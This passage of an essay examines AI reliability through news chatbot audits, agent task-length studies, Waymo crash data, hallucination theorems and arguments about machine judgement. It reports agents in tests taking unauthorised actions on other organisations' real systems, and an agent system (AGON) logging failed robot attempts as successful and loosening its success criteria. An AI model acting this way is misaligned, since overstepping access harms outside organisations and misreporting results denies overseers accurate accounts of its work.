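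Google objected to the method, saying that many responses counted as failures had offered useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in practice. The second point is fair, though errors about propaganda still matter. After NPR shared the queries on which Microsoft's Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Anyone repeating the test would find fewer errors, but only because Bing had gone back to abstaining on those questions, as with Twitter's abandoned cropping tool.

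NPR did not test how well people using a search engine would answer these 30 questions. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of a class got such questions right using ordinary search. That is an experienced teacher's guess, and nobody has checked it on these questions.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to measure whether chatbots give the same answer from one day to the next, which the other tests do not measure. From mid-July 2026 it asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as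 current, or gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, gives examples from the five models, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models correctly answered 2025 on some days but answered 2022 on others. On 4 August Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. Published figures were available, but Gemini calculated its own by subtracting the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August.

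A single audit would record the football answer as right or wrong depending on the day. If a chatbot is right on nine days out of ten, most people who ask will conclude that it is reliable on that question, and one in ten will be misled by an equally confident wrong answer. Full Fact plans more reports over the next year. If it keeps the same questions and updates the correct answers, it will have a kind of series that neither the BBC nor NewsGuard has produced.

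In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked several chatbots about online rumours just before publishing its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, though this count does not give an error rate. Grok, for example, wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. In those cases, human fact-checkers had supplied the missing information, and a better model without access to their work might have made the same mistake.

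More people are also relying on these answers. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey, 7% of online news consumers used AI assistants for news in 2025, according to the EBU, and 10% of respondents used chatbots for it in 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). If the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, as in the BBC's figures, while the number of users grew from 7 to 10 in every hundred and each user asked as many questions as before, the number of flawed answers would still rise by about 4%.

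### Capability and reliability

News tests measure short answers, but companies increasingly use *agents*, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, such as modifying software or booking a trip. Agents have improved quickly at such tasks, and reports of this progress can make them sound more dependable than they are.

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. From the results, it estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, this was about an hour. For an 80% success rate, it was only about 15 minutes.

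The first figure describes what the model can sometimes do. The second is closer to what an employer needs, though few employers would accept failure on one task in five. METR's figures suggest that reliability is rising along with capability. The 80% length had been doubling about as fast as the 50% length, roughly every seven months, and it has continued to grow with later models. If the 80% length grows from 15 minutes to an hour, models must also have become more reliable on 15-minute tasks. But reliability still lags behind capability, and METR's figures stop well short of the success rates at which people would leave a system unmonitored. Estimating the length at which a model succeeds 99.9% of the time would require thousands of correctly scored tasks.

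Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it will complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic for many tasks.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails consistently on some tasks or occasionally on all of them. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always complete the same seven tasks out of ten, or it may complete each of the ten on 70% of attempts. In the first case, users can learn which tasks not to give it, but in the second, they can't safely leave it unmonitored on any of them.

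*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a February 2026 paper by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes such as reworded instructions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. They tested 14 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly, despite large gains in capability. Stronger models have appeared since, so the finding may not hold for the best current systems. But a company that cites a higher success rate as a reason to remove its human checkers would need to show that reliability has improved too.

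### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases in which judges found that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations to nonexistent precedents. It held just over a hundred cases in May 2025 and several hundred by the end of the year.

This growth does not show that hallucination is getting worse, although some people take it as evidence of that. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so the count can't be converted into an error rate. Use of the tools was spreading, and after the first cases judges and opposing lawyers had good reason to check citations more carefully. The database also leaves out every invented citation that nobody noticed.

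The cases rule out one optimistic reading of the benchmarks, that by 2025 the models had improved enough to make the problem fade in the products people were using.

### Cars without drivers

In one field, driving, researchers have compared an automated system that has nobody at the controls with people doing the same task. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. A car can send a query to remote staff when its software has low confidence in what to do, but the staff do not drive the car and could not step in fast enough to prevent most crashes. The car's moment-to-moment driving is therefore unmonitored by the definition used here.

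In 2025 Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison of the company's cars with human drivers, covering 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took Waymo's crashes from reports the company must file with the federal government. They built the human benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, adjusting for the streets where Waymo operates and for unreported injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

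Critics point out that Waymo's own employees did the study and that the benchmark depends on their adjustments. The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, since the average includes drunk and exhausted people in old cars. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re addresses some of these objections. It used insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports, and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reduction was still 90%. Waymo was involved in both studies, but their methods have different weaknesses and their results point in the same direction.

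Deaths are harder to compare. Americans have about 1.3 fatal accidents for every 100 million miles they drive, so even ordinary human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, has argued for this reason that the companies cannot yet claim to have reduced deaths. A system with a good average can also make errors that a careful person would seldom make. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, in some cases after an update that was supposed to prevent this.

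Even so, this is the strongest evidence for the transitional view in any field. A driverless system appears to cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do, and the known biases are too small to explain the difference. However, driving has an unusually clear standard for success, because a crash counts as a failure whoever reports it, and Waymo could learn from millions of miles of driving. Nobody has a comparable record for judgements such as whether a poll would hurt a grieving family.

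### Failures that weaker systems could not produce

Every series discussed so far tracks errors that somebody had already thought to measure. More capable systems can also fail in ways that earlier ones could not. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, during tests, some of their agents had taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' real computer systems. In some cases people had set up the tests badly, but a chatbot from 2023 would have lacked the skill to do harm in the same tests.

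None of the news audits would record such incidents, and an agent involved in one might well have scored better than earlier systems at naming the current pope or debunking propaganda. The incidents are few, but a single break-in can do more damage than thousands of outdated answers. A company that judges its systems by how often they make familiar mistakes could give them more access and less supervision as that rate falls, even though the worst mistake they could make is becoming more serious.

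## Mathematical limits on accuracy, and what cannot be predicted

Measurements can show that error rates have fallen, but not whether they will stop falling before reaching a level people accept. Several groups of researchers have tried to answer that question with proofs. Their theorems establish limits, but working out which everyday failures those limits explain takes some care.

### Why true text can produce false statements

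Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three wrong dates. To explain such errors, they prove that a *base model*, the model produced by the first stage of training, will generate some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true.

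A model can avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating sentences from an error-free text. But such a model doesn't do the job of a base model, which is to assign realistic probabilities to the whole range of things people might write.

The proof compares generating statements with an easier task, labelling them as valid or not, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the statements to be labelled are drawn from the true training text, and half are picked at random from all the plausible false ones. A language model can be used for this task by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. If there are a million plausible false statements, the cut-off is one in a million.

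A model used this way can make two kinds of mistake. It may give a false statement a probability above the cut-off, in which case it will also generate that statement at least that often. Or it may give true statements too little probability. Probabilities must add up to one, so the missing probability goes to other statements, and if false statements greatly outnumber true ones, most of it goes to false ones. Both kinds of labelling mistake therefore lead to false output, which gives the bound:

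error rate ≥ 2 × mislabelling rate − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements. The factor of 2 appears because the mislabelling rate averages the two kinds of mistake, while the error rate includes both in full. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could fit the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

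A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E, the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, is about 0.5%. If a well-calibrated model would mislabel 10% of statements about birthdays, at least 19.5% of the birthday answers it generates will be false.

### Facts that appear only once

The mislabelling rate can be close to zero where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Birthdays have no pattern, so a model that has not read a person's birthday cannot work it out from other people's birthdays.

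Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts a model will lack. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them were of species she saw only once. The chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is then about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of this result, which did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

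The floor is approximate because the bound includes correction terms. The largest is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. It lowers the floor by almost 12 percentage points for a million examples but by only 1.5 points for 100 million. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the 2023 bound gives no meaningful limit once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. A second form avoids this problem but requires an extra assumption.

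The theorem also assumes that the training text is entirely true and that each question has one correct answer, which is chosen at random and can be written in only one way. Real training text contains falsehoods, so real base models should do worse. The result does not depend on the model's design or on whether it produces one word at a time.

The floor on hallucination applies only to calibrated models, and further training before release can change a model's calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated before that stage and less so after it. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, which they attribute to sources including a Scientific American article. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The floor comes from missing information, so a model can avoid it by obtaining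 the missing fact or declining to answer.

### Why models guess

Released models often guess instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore rank above one that has the same knowledge but abstains. Of ten popular tests that Kalai's team examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

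Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming the industry's tests rather than its own products. Their arithmetic is still sound. The incentive those tests create may help explain why refusals disappeared from NewsGuard's audits.

One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, t. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t.

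With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. It should answer at 80% confidence, where the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. The table gives the expected score from answering at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
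|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Some school examinations, including older versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests of AI models to do the same, because another specialised test of hallucination would have little influence while the main tests still rewarded guesses. Connecting a model to a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than admitting uncertainty when the search finds nothing useful.

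The rule works only if a model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Someone also has to choose the threshold, which means deciding how much worse a false answer is than none. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty depends on the use, but their scheme applies the same penalty to a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose.

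### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim more broadly that no language model, whatever its design, can avoid hallucinating if people use it to solve problems of every kind. They adapt a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

The proof uses a diagonal argument. It assigns a number to every language model and every possible question, then defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on.

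| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **yes** | yes |
| Model 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. If the questions allow more than two answers, the correct answer to question n can be chosen to differ from the answers of models 1 through n. Model 2 is then wrong on question 2 and every later question, and each model likewise makes infinitely many errors. More training does not help, because the list includes every model at every stage of its training.

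The proof defines the "correct" answers as ones that contradict the models' answers. It shows that no model can match every rule a computer could follow, but not that a model must be wrong about an ordinary fact, such as who is pope. Xu and colleagues also name specific problems that are too hard for current models. One is to list every string of a given length made from two letters. For strings of 30 letters, the list has more than a billion entries, so no person could write it out either.

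They acknowledge that a model that refuses to answer does not hallucinate, and that the proof does not apply to a model that gets information from outside its training examples, for instance from a database. They also remark that safety-critical decisions need humane judgements that are "very difficult, if not impossible, to compute". Many supporters of the limit view would agree, but this is an opinion, and none of the paper's theorems is about empathy or ethics.

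*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents hallucination as one of five limits that persist however large models become. The second is that models make good use of only part of a long document, and the third is that they tend to complete familiar patterns instead of reasoning. The fourth is that retrieval may supply irrelevant passages or more text than the model can use. The fifth is that models that handle both pictures and text misread the pictures, because text dominates their training.

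Only some of the items on this list rest on theorems about every possible model. Much of the rest concerns how current models work, and the paper suggests design changes to reduce these problems. Sometimes different training is enough, as a small example from Kalai and colleagues shows. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that there were two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Such models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, which the same company had trained to write out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted the one D.

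Mohsin and colleagues also conclude from the diagonal argument that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Their proof that every model makes infinitely many errors contains a slip. It assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it tests each model only once. Xu and colleagues prove the same claim without this slip, but even a sound proof of infinitely many errors would not show that errors are common.

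### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many, but the chance that any given question from a user gets a wrong answer is less than one in a million.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a theorem. They accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version of it, but they also prove that, with enough correct training data, the probability of an error can be as close to zero as anyone likes. They conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the training method, not the diagonal argument.

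The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that memorises the answers to all the questions in its training data up to a certain length and returns a blank for anything else. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many shorter ones, so a large enough sample will include nearly all the questions people ask. This takes too much data to be practical. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10<sup>28</sup> possible strings of just 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues say that the program is only a device for the proof, and that practical systems could need less data if they exploited the regularities of language.

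The theorem therefore removes an argument for pessimism but gives little reason for optimism. It also assumes that the training answers are correct and that people will keep asking the same kinds of questions. It does not account for changes in the correct answers over time, which matter a great deal for news.

### Which failures the theorems explain

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains invented references fairly well. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each made up a different one without searching the web. The title is an obscure fact with no pattern behind it, and scoring rules reward guessing. The fake precedents in the New York lawyer's brief look similar, although nobody can calculate a minimum error rate for legal citations without knowing how many precedents appear only once in the training text.

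Other failures have different causes. The chatbots that named Francis as pope after his death repeated an outdated fact that had appeared many times. Perplexity altered a quotation about the Birmingham strike although it had access to the relevant articles, so the error did not come from missing information. MSN's software promoted falsehoods that other publishers had written. Kalai and colleagues mention both outdated patterns and bad source material as causes of error, but their minimum error rate for facts that appear once in the training data does not cover them.

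The diagonal argument explains none of these cases. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the clearest everyday example of the argument, a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model produced would be wrong, because the model would have generated it. A news service does not need to answer requests like this.

Kalai and colleagues allow any set of outputs to count as errors, so the set could include offensive polls like the one about Lilie James's death. The bound would then imply that a model that often mislabels such polls as acceptable will also generate them, but it would not determine how often a model must mislabel them. Editors' decisions about whether to put a poll beside a report of a young woman's death follow a pattern that others can learn, unlike arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The theorems therefore give no reason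 to think that software must make this mistake, though they also don't guarantee that it will learn to avoid subtler ones.

### Predicting children's lives

Data sometimes lack the information a prediction needs because nobody could have recorded it in time. The best-known test of this problem is the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition based on a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The study oversampled births to unmarried mothers. Researchers surveyed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, interviewing parents, teachers and eventually the children themselves. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that 160 teams competed. The teams had to use the data up to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

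The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child. They could train their models on 2,121 cases that included the child's grades, and the organisers scored the predictions on cases the teams had not seen. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average for every child. The best score for grades was 0.19, according to Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. This means the typical error was only about 10% smaller than it would have been from guessing the average. Results for the other five outcomes were also poor, and the best entries did only modestly better than a regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

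*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the scores are hard to compare because some outcomes were much rarer than others. In the training data, 23% of cases involved job training but only 6% involved eviction. It is therefore unwise to use the scores to rank the outcomes by difficulty, but the predictions were still poor.

Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed. They divide prediction error into two parts. *Irreducible error* comes from differences in results between children whose recorded data are identical, and no method can remove it without new data. *Learning error* comes from failing to work out the average result for such children, and better methods or more cases can reduce it.

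The interviews gave examples of irreducible error. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood until her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The death came after the last survey used for the predictions, so nobody could have included it. Charles, who attended an online school, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. That term he studied in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered once his mother ended the arrangement. In other cases, the survey missed relevant facts that already existed. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps thanks to grandparents and an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school. Hennessey said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but that answer didn't show that their relationship included physical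 fights.

Asking more questions would reduce irreducible error but make learning harder. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and let them interact only in pairs, a model would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from data on about 2,000 children. Lundberg and colleagues studied only one outcome. They expect similar results elsewhere but say this needs testing.

A much broader test followed in October 2026. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight and household income, which change slowly or follow from earlier measurements. For the median outcome, the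 full procedure beat a single-variable model by 0.01.

These are interim results from half the sample. The researchers used standard methods and did not test newer ones, including language models. They also predicted outcomes six years ahead, whereas agencies that use such predictions often look only weeks or months ahead, which should be easier. On the other hand, they trained and tested on children of the same age in the same years, while an agency has to apply patterns from past cases to new ones.

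Better information can help more than a larger sample. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study of births in which a small survey gave better predictions than records on far more people, largely because it asked about plans to have children. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports a more encouraging result for AI. Using essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958, the models made predictions that were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessments, though according to the paper this may not hold for today's pupils. Essays may contain information that survey questions miss. Poor predictions from one set of data therefore do not show that an outcome is unpredictable from other data. Still, nobody could have predicted the death of Bella's father from an essay written at nine.

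### Handing over the hard cases

People face these limits too. Lundberg and colleagues' division of error applies to an expert's predictions as much as to a program's, and a person who has never come across a stranger's birthday cannot state it reliably. Most people would admit they don't know it, because making up birthdays would soon embarrass them. Anyone who uses these limits to argue that a decision should stay with people has to show that people would have better information or use the same information better. Whether experts use it better than statistical formulas do is a separate question, which researchers have studied for decades.

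Software that abstains avoids a false answer but leaves the case undecided. Sometimes that does not matter, as when a news page can appear without a poll. But a child-protection agency that receives a report about a family must decide whether to investigate, so if its software returns "I don't know", a person has to make the decision. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases a month and its software is confident enough to decide 80% of them. At twenty minutes each, the other 2,000 would take staff about 670 hours, or the working time of four full-time employees. An agency that bought the software to dismiss those employees will be tempted to let it decide cases with less confidence.

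The person who takes over also needs a way to get information that was unavailable to the software. Someone who telephoned Charles's mother that term might have heard about the basement, but with only the survey answers from his first nine years, they would have had no better basis than the algorithm for predicting a bad report.

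## Judgement and calculation

A person who takes over a case from software may find that no rule settles it. *Judgement* is the ability to decide such a case well, for reasons one can be asked to give. Many supporters of the limit view think automated systems lack this ability and will never acquire it, however accurate they become on ordinary cases.

### The case no rule foresaw

Laws have to be general, but Aristotle observed in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that on some subjects no general statement is always correct. The legislator writes a law that suits most cases, knowing that it will sometimes give the wrong result. When it does, someone should correct the law by deciding as the legislator would have if he had known of the case. Aristotle calls this correction *equity*. He compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

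In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a child's electric toy car is harder to classify. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edge of a rule *open texture* and gives two reasons why better drafting cannot remove it. People who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. When they banned cars, they chose a quiet park over the convenience of drivers, but they had not chosen between quiet and a child's enjoyment of a toy. Rules for interpreting the ban would not remove the uncertainty either, because they would also contain general words. A rigid definition would settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark", before anyone knew the facts.

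Hart thought that most cases were clear and that some fields needed much less judgement than others. A legislature can simply ban killing, with a few exceptions such as self-defence, because so little outweighs the protection of life, but it cannot list everything that counts as taking reasonable care.

The American legal scholar Lon Fuller answered an earlier version of Hart's example with a case that only seems clear. Suppose some patriots want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech. But according to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller thought nobody could know whether the ban on vehicles covered it without asking what the ban was for.

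Fuller's truck is harder for automation than the toy car. Software that refers uncertain cases to a person might refer the toy car, but it might confidently refuse the truck because the word "vehicle" fits it so well. Rules for news sites have the same problem. A rule against polls beside reports of deaths would have stopped the poll about Lilie James, but it would also stop a harmless poll on an actor's best film beside his obituary, and it would allow a poll beside a report of a kidnapping.

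### The argument for a permanent gap

The argument from such cases to the limit view has four steps:

1. Nobody can write down in advance how to handle every case.
2. Handling an unforeseen case takes a grasp of what matters in the situation.
3. Automated systems lack that grasp.
4. Their errors in such cases will therefore persist, however much developers improve them.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known version of this argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Notes from a class he gave at the University of Houston, *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), include two of his reasons. One is that recognising things by rules leads to a regress. A rule for recognising plants mentions leaves and bark, so anyone using it needs rules for recognising them, and then rules for recognising whatever those rules mention. At some point people must recognise something without a rule,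 and if they can do that with a leaf, they may be able to do it with the whole plant.

Dreyfus's other reason concerns relevance. Someone betting on a horse race will look at the jockey's record, but countless other facts might matter, such as a quarrel between the jockey and the horse's owner. No list could include them all, yet a person who hears about the quarrel sees at once that it might affect the race. According to The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus thought that no computer could imitate this vague sense that something hard to define matters.

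Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, distinguishes judgement from *reckoning* in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Reckoning is a kind of informed calculation, at which computers excel. The University of Toronto summarises his idea of judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Smith thinks that no existing kind of AI will achieve it, nor any kind that researchers have yet proposed. (The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a different argument, that people should keep some decisions from computers even if computers could make them.)

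### Systems that learn

The first step of the argument is true, but it matters less than it used to. In a 1988 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described the theory they opposed, in which brains and computers both produce intelligent behaviour by manipulating symbols according to formal rules. Today's language models learn from examples, much as Hart's judges extend a rule by comparing a new case with clear ones. They do not work from a list of written rules about parks or polls.

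The brothers accepted that neural networks could do without written rules, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and something like a human body. Their case therefore depends on the third step, the claim that machines do not grasp what matters.

Whether that is true depends on what "grasp" means. If it means reliably picking out what matters in new situations, people can test for it, and a system that passes has it. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had made a related complaint in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), where he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist.

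Later events supported Papert. In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus* (1998), Dreyfus used chess and driving to show how people outgrow rules. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reads 10, while a better one listens for the engine straining. He may have been right about how people acquire these skills, but a computer had already beaten the world chess champion, and Waymo's cars now appear to cause far fewer injuries than human drivers. Driving is the stronger counterexample, because the rules of chess fix what is relevant, while streets are full of things that nobody listed in advance. But the cars still fail in some situations. In Austin, some drove past stopped school buses.

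Smith seems to mean something else by a grasp of what matters, since his definition includes commitment and responsibility. In that sense, a system without judgement might still make the decision a good judge would have made. The fourth step would then fail, because errors would not follow from a lack of judgement. The objection to using the system would be normative, and would remain even if its results improved.

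Tests of judgement need new cases. If a chatbot explained why the memorial truck should stay, that would be weak evidence of judgement, because lawyers have written about Fuller's truck since 1958 and the chatbot's training text probably includes their explanations.

### Can an optimiser respond to norms?

Even if machines lack judgement now, they may acquire it later. In the preprint *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) tries to prove that systems like today's language models cannot. The argument concerns *norms*, which are standards, such as "do not assert what the evidence does not support", that apply even in situations no list of rules covers. Sarma argues that a system governed by norms must rule out some actions entirely, rather than weigh their drawbacks against their benefits, and must be able to stop when it is about to take one.

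According to this argument, language models have neither ability because developers train them to maximise a single score that combines all their goals. If accuracy earns 100 points and pleasing the user at its expense earns 101, the system will sacrifice accuracy. It also always moves on to a high-scoring output, even when continuing would be wrong. Sarma explains the New York lawyer's invented precedents this way, and adds that ChatGPT said the cases were real when the lawyers asked.

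Sarma therefore calls "waiting for better AI" a paradox. More training makes a model's output look more like the product of judgement without giving the model any judgement, so its remaining errors become harder to notice. In the terms used earlier, this limit is architectural. The argument applies to every system that does nothing but maximise a score, whatever its size, but it leaves open whether a different design could respond to norms.

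One weakness of the proof is that a single score can give one goal absolute priority. If accuracy earns 100 points and pleasing the user can never earn more than 10, no amount of pleasing will make up for an inaccuracy. This scheme doesn't need the infinite penalties that Sarma rejects as unstable. A trained model may still break the priority because training is imperfect, but that is a reliability problem.

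Sarma's account of people causes a bigger problem. Evolution favoured ancestors who reproduced successfully, yet Sarma says people are not reproduction-maximisers, because the mental mechanisms evolution produced now work by their own logic. The same may be true of a language model. Training adjusted the network to raise a score, but the network normally answers questions without using that score. Sarma needs to show why training turns a model into a pure maximiser when evolution did not make people into one.

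It is also unclear what evidence could count against the theory. Sarma says outside observers can establish that a system lacks the capacity to respond to norms, but can never establish that a system has this capacity, so even perfect behaviour would not refute the theory. However, Sarma also predicts that optimising systems will break down in new situations, under pressure from users and when goals conflict. People can measure error rates in all three conditions, and these matter more to someone relying on the system than whether it counts as an agent.

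### A boundary that moves

In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name, whose AI agents develop research ideas, run experiments and write papers. After more than a thousand rounds of work across more than ten fields, the developers listed 22 kinds of failure under the heading "Where Human Judgment Is Irreducible".

Many of these errors are failures to notice what matters. In one robotics project, the robot never touched its target in 1,280 attempts, and the AI system recorded every attempt as completed normally. When an algorithm kept failing, the system sometimes relaxed the definition of success, until it accepted a tracking error of five metres. It also gave up on ideas after one bad result, although first experiments usually fail because of some small mistake.

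Sun and colleagues classify 22 failures by the least intervention that fixes each one. Six need only better prompts or further checks by other agents. Another four need a person to supply a reusable standard instruction. The other 12 need a person to work out a new response each time or to watch continuously. The system cannot detect 10 of the 22 failures, so they would not trigger a request for help.

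These are the developers' own observations, without failure rates or a comparison with human research teams. Their classification is also inconsistent, since they describe giving up too early as visible and fixable in one table but as invisible and unsolved in another.

Despite the word "irreducible", Sun and colleagues call the boundary a snapshot and expect it to move as models improve. They attribute the worst failures, including a lack of scientific taste, to the abilities of current models. They have drawn the boundary only once, so they have predicted this movement but not observed it. Even so, their list gives no evidence that people will always be needed, only that they still are.

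### Formulas against experts

Real experts often predict less accurately than simple formulas, but the argument for a permanent gap compares machines with a person who sees what matters. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained people's predictions with a formula's, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them.

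Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula, which applies Aristotle's idea of equity to a prediction. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone can see that the 90% no longer holds, even though broken legs are too rare for the formula to include.

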